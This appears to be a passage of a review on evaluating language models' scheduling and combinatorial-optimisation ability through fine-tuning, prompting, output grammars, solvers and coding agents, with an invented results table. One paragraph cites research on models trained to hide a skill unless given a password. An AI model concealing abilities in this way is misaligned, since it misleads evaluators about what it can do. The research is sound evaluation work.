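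Fine-tuning can also teach a model the right form of answer without teaching it to solve the problem. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instances of each of two problems. One was minor-embedding, or fitting a network of variables onto the fixed wiring of a quantum computer, and the other was colouring a network with three colours. About half the instances had no solution, and the model had to give a solution or declare that none existed.

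| Model | Embedding: right about solvability | Embedding: valid solution | Colouring: right about solvability | Colouring: valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama, one attempt | 98.5% | 11.2% | 83.1% | 2.3% |
| Trained Llama, best of eight | 99.9% | 23.4% | 89.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no task training | 77.5% | 31.2% | 62.3% | 24.3% |

The columns for valid solutions cover only the solvable instances. On these, the trained model nearly always answered correctly that an embedding existed, but it rarely produced a valid one. It may have learned to classify instances by simple clues such as the number of links, since Wang and colleagues used tests of that kind to label some of the unsolvable instances. Its accuracy on unsolvable instances fell from 99.8% to 75.6% when the embedding instances came from a different distribution, which fits this explanation.

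Ten thousand examples therefore taught the model to attempt solutions, but not to reliably produce valid ones. This is evidence against the general claim that small models can solve combinatorial problems and merely answer in the wrong form. The claim could still hold for job shops, where a feasible answer is much easier to find than a valid colouring.

### Measuring how much a model had to learn

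*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish precisely between elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the model already has, and teaching, in which training adds one. Both can start from the same zero-shot score, because that score doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it.

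Their measure is based on surprise. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of training example i just before the model learns from it, and let L be the finished model's average cost on new problems. The excess description length over n examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose two models both start at 10 bits per answer and finish at 2 bits after 100 examples. The first falls to 2 bits after one example, so its EDL is 8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its EDL is about 400 bits. Comparing scores from before and after training would not distinguish the two models, even though the second had to absorb about fifty times as much information.

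Donoway and colleagues illustrate elicitation with the question "What is 2 + 2?" A model could reply "4" or "A simple addition problem". If it can already add, it may need only one example to learn which kind of reply the user wants. A model that describes how to solve a scheduling problem may also be able to solve it but be giving the wrong kind of reply. If so, a few examples of solved schedules should correct this.

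Experiments on other tasks suggest that fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, sometimes a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gained by fine-tuning. So few parameters could hardly store a new skill. The scheduling studies trained millions of parameters, so they don't provide this evidence of existing ability.

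Model size seems to matter, though. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. The job-shop studies used models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, near the sizes at which this method failed. If the result carries over to scheduling, the large training sets in those studies probably taught the models much of what they could do afterwards.

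Failed prompts don't prove that an ability is absent. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the skill out without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompts with solved examples worked moderately well. Llama 3.1 8B could therefore still have a hidden ability to schedule, even though changing the prompt did not help it. In controlled experiments, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that an ability that seemed to have disappeared after fine-tuning could return after a little more training. In principle, instruction tuning could have hidden an ability to schedule in the same way, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

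### Experiments that would tell the two apart

The simplest test is to fine-tune copies of one model on 1, 10 and 100 solved job-shop problems, then try each copy on new instances with four, nine and 100 operations. If ten examples were enough to make the model produce feasible schedules instead of advice, it almost certainly had the necessary skill already. If its schedules were complete but infeasible, the training had made it attempt the problem and revealed that it fails to carry out the solution correctly.

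A full learning curve would show when a model learns the format and when it learns to schedule. Donoway and colleagues expect format to come early, because it contains little information, and ability to come later. In a line such as "J2-M2: 193+74 -> 267", the punctuation is format and the duration, 74, is copied from the problem, so an evaluator should measure the loss on the start times and the order of the operations. Scoring the whole line would mix quick progress on format with slower progress on scheduling.

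Fine-tuning can produce a sudden improvement by teaching a new ability as well as by eliciting an existing one. If a model needs every part of a task to succeed, teaching can cause a jump only after training has covered the last part. When each example shows one of 100 equally common parts at random, covering them all takes about 519 examples on average. An improvement after five examples therefore suggests elicitation, while one after 500 could come from teaching, even if both curves are equally steep.

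Another test would teach the format without teaching how to schedule. It would train the model on correct schedules but calculate the loss only on the layout, leaving out every number and every choice of job. This wouldn't directly train the model to do the arithmetic, so any gain in feasibility would be strong evidence that it already could. Pairing each problem with the schedule for a different problem would also teach the layout, but it would train the model to ignore the durations in the question. Random feasible schedules avoid this, but they teach the model to follow the rules, so they could show only whether it could already find short schedules.

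An evaluator could also train a model on some types of problem and test it on others. Jiang and colleagues tested their routing models on cities arranged in unfamiliar clusters, and feasibility stayed at 100%, but the routing problems were the same ones used in training. They also trained a single model on all seven of their problems together, which left no new type to test for transfer. An evaluator could train a model on tours, vehicle routes and vertex covers, then ask it in ordinary words for a job-shop schedule and count descriptive and feasible answers separately. If the descriptions disappeared but the schedules were still infeasible, the training would have changed the kind of answer the model gives without giving it the ability to schedule.

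## Changing the prompt, the answer format or the tools

Fine-tuning may teach a model the skill that the evaluator wants to measure. Changing only the prompt avoids this problem. If a new prompt gets the model to write schedules instead of describing how to make them, the model already had that ability. Results are harder to interpret when the evaluator adds output rules or tools, because a program does part of the work.

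### Prompts that turn a description into steps

In *Self-Guiding Exploration for Combinatorial Problems*, Iklassov, Du and colleagues (2024) had the model describe how to solve a problem as the first stage of solving it. They prompted it to list all possible methods for the problem, then the steps of each method. The model judged whether each step was easy, carried out the easy steps and applied the whole procedure again to the hard ones. They also prompted it to criticise and revise its results and to combine them into one answer.

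They tested GPT-4 on six types of problem, including job scheduling. The table shows its average optimality gaps on scheduling problems of three sizes.

| Prompting method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 105.3% | 108.2% | 117.6% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 79.4% | 85.2% | 89.3% |
| Revising its own answer | 71.7% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Splitting the task into parts | 44.2% | 49.8% | 56.0% |
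| Self-Guiding Exploration | 9.3% | 21.3% | 22.9% |

The full Self-Guiding Exploration method called the model about 58 times per problem. The written-reasoning method had the same number of calls, so extra calls alone don't explain the gain. But the written-reasoning method took the most common answer, when a program could have picked the shortest feasible schedule. The comparison therefore makes Self-Guiding Exploration look somewhat better than it is.

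This also tests more than prompting, since GPT-4 could write and run Python code. Iklassov and colleagues consider that tool crucial, and models without it did much worse. But GPT-4 had the tool for the direct request too, and its schedules were still about twice as long as the optimum. The tool seems to have helped little until the prompts led the model through a method.

Gaps don't show how many answers were infeasible or missing. In a later comparison, Liu and colleagues list a job-shop feasibility rate of 87% for Self-Guiding Exploration, compared with 7% for GPT-4o asked directly. Its answers had an average gap of 38.6% and took 216 seconds each, compared with about five seconds for the direct request. These results are dated, but they show that testing a 2024 model with only a direct request could badly underestimate what it could do with more guidance.

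### Rules on what the model can write

Even when a prompt asks for a schedule, the model can reply with advice. An output rule prevents this by restricting the tokens the model can choose. In a February 2026 study, Liu and colleagues use a grammar, a precise description of every permitted text. For a job shop, the text must start with the word "Schedule", followed by a bracketed list of job numbers for each machine, then the objective value.

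Before the model generates each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a text that the grammar permits. It sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to "To", as in "To minimise the makespan", and 1% to "Schedule". If the grammar allows only "Schedule" as the opening, its probability rises to 100%, which makes a descriptive response impossible.

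The model can still produce an infeasible schedule, because the grammar controls only the form of the answer. For the three-job instance, the grammar would accept [[2, 2, 2], [0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 0]], which puts Job 2 on M0 three times and leaves the other two jobs off that machine. A separate repair program makes the answer feasible by deleting repeated jobs, inserting missing ones, and changing the order where jobs would wait for one another in a circle.

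Repair cost little quality in the two problems for which Liu and colleagues switched it off:

| Problem | Feasible without repair | Gap without repair | Feasible with repair | Gap with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour | 94% | 0.89% | 100% | 0.92% |
| Vehicle routing | 85% | 3.41% | 100% | 3.52% |

If the routes that were already feasible kept their average gap of 3.41%, the repaired 15% must have averaged about 4.1%. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the objective, repair worsens its value by at most a constant times the size of the violation. The loss was small here partly because they had fine-tuned the model, so it rarely broke a rule by much, and a model without that fine-tuning could lose far more.

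This study also can't show how a grammar affects a model that normally gives advice, because its model had already learned the format through fine-tuning. Removing the grammar raised the gap for tours only from 0.92% to 0.95%.

A 100% feasibility rate after repair comes from the repair program, which would also turn a meaningless list of job numbers into a feasible schedule. To measure what the model can do, evaluators need the rate before repair, which ranged from 81% to 97% across the seven problems in this study.

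A strict format can also hurt performance by leaving the model no room to work through the problem. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* cites earlier research in which format restrictions reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Letting the model reason freely first and applying the grammar only to the final answer would avoid this.

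### Stating the problem for a solver

That August 2026 paper tests a different approach, in which the model describes the problem and a solver finds the schedule. The two researchers designed a small formal language, SDDL, with seven kinds of statement. For the three-job instance, a model would write nine task statements such as `task("a", machine="m0", duration=105)` and six order statements such as `before("a", "b")`. A few more would set the objective and limit each machine to one job at a time. A fixed program translates these statements for OR-Tools, so the model never writes solver code.

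An independent program checks the resulting schedule against the original problem, and each attempt gets one of four labels:

- *Feasible*: the schedule keeps every rule of the original problem.
- *Infeasible*: the solver returned a schedule, but it breaks a rule.
- *No solution*: the process ended without a schedule, for example because the solver found the stated rules contradictory.
- *Run failure*: the process broke down, for example because the model's text was unreadable. A descriptive response would end up here.

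The infeasible label matters because a solver can find an optimal schedule for a problem that the model has described incorrectly. Suppose a model's description of the three-job instance omits only the rule that M2 takes one job at a time. The solver would correctly report a makespan of 451 as optimal for that description, but the schedule would run Job 2 on M2 while Job 1 is still there. The true minimum is 488.

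The researchers used 300 problems from *SCHEDBench*, 100 of them job shops and 200 project problems. Models answered directly, wrote OR-Tools code with the help of a guide, or used SDDL with its specification. They had one attempt and no solved examples. Feasibility rates for five of the thirteen models were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
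| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 51.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 |

GPT-5.4 gave one feasible schedule when it answered directly and 155 when it wrote code. It understood the rules of at least those 155 problems well enough to state them in code, so its direct answers failed for another reason. But even with access to a solver, three models had lower feasibility rates when they wrote code, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate fell from 22.0% to 12.0%.

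The failure labels show what SDDL changed for Qwen3.5-27B. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 300.

| Qwen3.5-27B, of 300 problems | Feasible | Infeasible or no solution | Run failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver code | 65 | 47 | 188 |
| SDDL | 166 | 86 | 48 |

The simpler language prevented 140 run failures, and feasible schedules rose by 101. The other 39 became a different kind of failure. Much of the model's trouble with solver code therefore came from writing a program that runs, but a faithful description of the problem was a further obstacle. (In GraphArena, code had also replaced some wrong answers with missing ones.)

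Schedule quality improved even more. The median gap of Qwen's feasible schedules fell from 395.8% for direct answers to zero with SDDL, although the two medians cover different sets of problems. This improvement came from the solver, since the model made no scheduling decisions.

SDDL would probably not have helped Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the models in the first reports of descriptive responses. In pilot tests, models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters rarely produced a valid description, and under 5% of their attempts were feasible. Both Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B are well below that size.

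### Programs that search and programs that model

A model that writes code can also program the search itself instead of leaving it to a solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, from May 2026, compares the two approaches on 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances. In one condition, models wrote a complete search method in plain Python. In the other two, they stated only the variables, rules and objective, and OR-Tools did the search. They used OR-Tools' Python interface in one of these and MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language, in the other. The models had up to four rounds to repair programs that crashed or ran too slowly, and each final program had 256 seconds per instance.

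An answer counted as correct only if it was feasible and, for optimisation problems, optimal. The rates are in percent:

| Model | Own search in Python | OR-Tools from Python | OR-Tools from MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4 | 70.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1 | 43.9 | 30.0 |

Every model did better when it stated the problem through the Python interface than when it wrote its own search. With MiniZinc, two of the models did worse than with their own search, even though the solver was the same one the Python interface used. The paper suggests that models are less fluent in MiniZinc. The advice in its title therefore holds only when the model knows the formal language well.

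When MiniZinc programs did return an answer, it was the most likely to be correct, while plain Python programs were the most likely to return a wrong answer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 39% of the answers from plain Python were wrong, compared with 11% from MiniZinc.

The researchers also asked the models to make their programs efficient. Median speed rose by only 3% to 12%, and many instances became slower. The share of correct answers changed little for the two stronger models, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 43.9% to 36.5% with OR-Tools. The researchers call this the "heuristic trap", in which the model adds a shortcut that it hasn't verified. In the three-job instance, for example, M2 has 480 minutes of work, so the makespan can't be shorter than that. A model might wrongly add this lower limit to the program as an upper limit. The best schedule takes 488 minutes, so the solver would then report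 that no schedule exists.

Most wrong answers from the solver-based programs had a simpler cause, a mistranslation of the problem into code. The researchers examined the code behind 750 OR-Tools answers that broke the original rules and found this kind of mistake in every one. In 38% of them, the largest group, the code left out one or two rules from a long description. In another 16%, it modelled the standard version of a familiar problem instead of the one in the text.

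### Planning with repeated repairs

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, first published in December 2025, the model translates a written task into PDDL, the usual formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planner looks for a plan. Further calls to the model then use the error messages to repair the PDDL description, up to four times. The May 2026 version includes results for newer models. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

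| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks, disguised names | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |

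On the first four tasks, GPT-5.4 could describe nearly every problem but often failed to solve it. With the planner, GPT-5.4 performs as well as Gemini 3 Flash, so those results alone don't show how the two models differ without it.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the plans were correct. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on a task varied by up to 12 percentage points. The changes in calendar scheduling and meeting planning are smaller than that and may be noise, but the gains of 51 to 93 points on the other tasks are far too large to come from an unreliable judge.

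A planner can also make results worse. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner. A model that scores low with tools may therefore still be able to solve the problem without them.

### Agents that write their own solvers

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (November 2026) seems to contradict the warning about the heuristic trap. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their main target was a job shop with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, or 100,000 operations. No schedule can finish in less than 522,298 time units, the length of the longest job, and the best known schedule took 533,080.

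Sixteen sessions worked on this instance without human help, each with a five-hour limit. The task text included the rules and a target makespan. Fifteen sessions delivered a feasible schedule, and five beat the best known makespan. The best session reached a makespan of 527,000 in 102 minutes and cost about $10.

The agent in that session first wrote programs that tried to shorten a schedule directly, and they made little progress. It succeeded after it fixed a target makespan T and gave each operation a window of permitted start times. If a job takes L in total and an operation has e time units of work before it in that job, the operation can start no earlier than e and no later than e + T − L. In the three-job instance with T = 488, Job 1 takes 424 minutes, leaving 64 to spare. Its operation on M1 can therefore start between 193 and 257, and in the OR-Tools schedule it starts at 212. The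 agent's program keeps every operation inside its window and each job's operations in order, and moves operations until none overlap on a machine. It then lowers T and starts again.

The researchers ran this program unchanged on all ten instances of the same family. They gave two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, the same 16 processor cores and 30 minutes:

| Solver | Average gap to the lower limit | Range |
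|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | 0.53% | 0.0–1.6% |
| Hexaly | 3.30% | 2.4–4.2% |
| CP Optimizer | 3.79% | 2.6–5.3% |

The agent's program improved the best known schedule for all ten instances. Two of the new schedules reached the lower limit, which proved them optimal. In a later 24-hour session, an agent improved the program and solved two more instances.

Other agent-written programs improved results on 11 of 32 unsolved problems in which operations can choose between machines, and on 7 of 10 problems with transport robots. But on 21 further robot problems, where the machines rather than the robots were the bottleneck, an earlier method based on CP Optimizer did better on 20 and equally well on one. The agents did best where an instance had a regular structure that a general solver doesn't exploit. Real factories are often less regular. The commercial solvers ran with default settings,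 and the comparison leaves out the time the agent needed to write its program.

The two studies of search code are compatible. The models in the May study wrote a single program to handle every instance of a problem, and the repair rounds gave them no feedback on whether answers were correct. The agents in the November study could work on one instance for hours, test several methods and discard the bad ones. They also used newer models and succeeded if they beat a known schedule, which doesn't require an optimal answer.

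More time didn't always prevent an early stop. Three of the ten sessions on one of the problems with a choice of machines ended on their own after using 4% to 7% of their five hours.

A model that succeeds with a solver has understood the problem well enough to state its rules. It may still be unable to carry out the search itself, just as a model that writes a correct Tower of Hanoi program may be unable to write out the moves. The job-shop agent also chose and programmed the search method, but a processor ran the search and could try 40 million changes without progress before restarting. The result is strong evidence that the model can design a search, but little evidence of whether it can keep track of a schedule in text.

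### A sequence of controls for a descriptive response

When a model describes a method instead of giving a schedule, an evaluator can look for the cause by changing the request in seven ways. The sequence below is a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established standard. The wording of the problem should stay the same throughout, because rewording alone changed feasibility rates in *SCHEDBench*.

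| Control | What an improvement points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the output format and add one solved example | a habit of explaining, or an unclear request | the model may learn the method from the example |
| 2. Ask for any feasible schedule | trouble with optimising | running the jobs one after another is enough |
| 3. Shrink the instance | length, or errors that accumulate | guessing often works on tiny instances |
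| 4. Raise the output and reasoning limits | cut-off replies, or too little working | extra reasoning may help with several problems at once |
| 5. Take several samples | unreliable execution | a few lucky answers can look like an ability |
| 6. Ask the model to check a given schedule | knowledge of the rules, if it does well | always replying "feasible" can score well |
| 7. Allow code | trouble with execution, not understanding | the solver does the search |

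The first control changes the answer format and adds an example, so an evaluator should also test the format without the example. If the model produces feasible schedules with the format alone, it didn't need to learn the method from the prompt. The format must leave room for the model to work through the problem before its final answer.

The second control works differently for timetables, where even a feasible answer can be hard to find. For a job shop, the evaluator should compare each makespan with the serial schedule's to see whether the model has done any scheduling.

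Results on small instances should be compared with random guessing. When two jobs each use the same two machines, there are four ways to order the jobs on the machines, and at least three are feasible. If the answer lists only those orders, a random guess is feasible at least 75% of the time. Requiring start times makes guessing much harder.

For repeated samples, Liu and colleagues give the number of independent attempts needed for at least one success with probability 1 − δ, where p is the feasibility rate of a single attempt:

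N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, a model needs 42 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help a user only if a program can pick out the feasible schedule, so the evaluator should always report the success rate for a single attempt as well.

In the checking test, half the schedules should be feasible and half should contain one planted fault, such as the 55-minute overlap on M2 in the infeasible answer to the three-job instance. The model should have to name the fault. Even with this design, finding a fault is a different task from avoiding one while writing a schedule.

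The following rates are invented. Three models each receive 100 job-shop problems with ten jobs and ten machines. When asked plainly, each model describes a method about 90 times and gives two feasible schedules. Controls 2 to 5 each keep the fixed format and example from control 1 and make one further change. Control 7 uses the original instances and allows code. The figure for control 6 is the share of correct verdicts, and all other figures are feasibility rates.

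| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1. Format and example | 81% | 6% | 3% |
| 2. Any feasible schedule | 85% | 55% | 4% |
| 3. Three jobs, three machines | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| 4. Higher limits | 90% | 76% | 5% |
| 5. Best of eight samples | 94% | 36% | 4% |
| 6. Checking a schedule | 95% | 91% | 53% |
| 7. Code allowed | 97% | 92% | 7% |

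Model A could already schedule, since it did so when given a format and one example. Its descriptions were therefore probably a habit or a reasonable reading of an unclear request. The evaluator could be fairly confident of this if the format without the example gave a similar rate.

Model B stopped describing methods after the first control, but nearly all its schedules were infeasible, so the descriptions had hidden an inability to carry out the methods. The model can interpret the rules correctly, since it checks schedules well and can state the problem in code. The large gain from higher limits suggests that it needs to write down more intermediate results. Eight independent attempts at 6% would give at least one feasible schedule 39% of the time, close to the 36% in the table, so the successes seem to be due to chance rather than a few easy instances. The schedules behind the 55% for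 any feasible schedule need to be compared with the serial makespan. If most of their makespans equal it, the model has learned only to avoid overlaps by running one job at a time.

None of the controls helps Model C much. Its 53% in the checking test is barely better than guessing. If eight attempts were independent and each had a 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 22% of the time. The observed rate is only 4%, so the model probably solves the same few instances each time. With 100 instances, the differences between 3%, 4% and 5% are too small to interpret, since an observed 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%.

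The evaluator still can't conclude that Model C lacks the ability to schedule. The low rate with code may only mean that the model programs badly, as small models often do, and the model may have misread the checking question. The next test would be to fine-tune it on a handful of solved instances.
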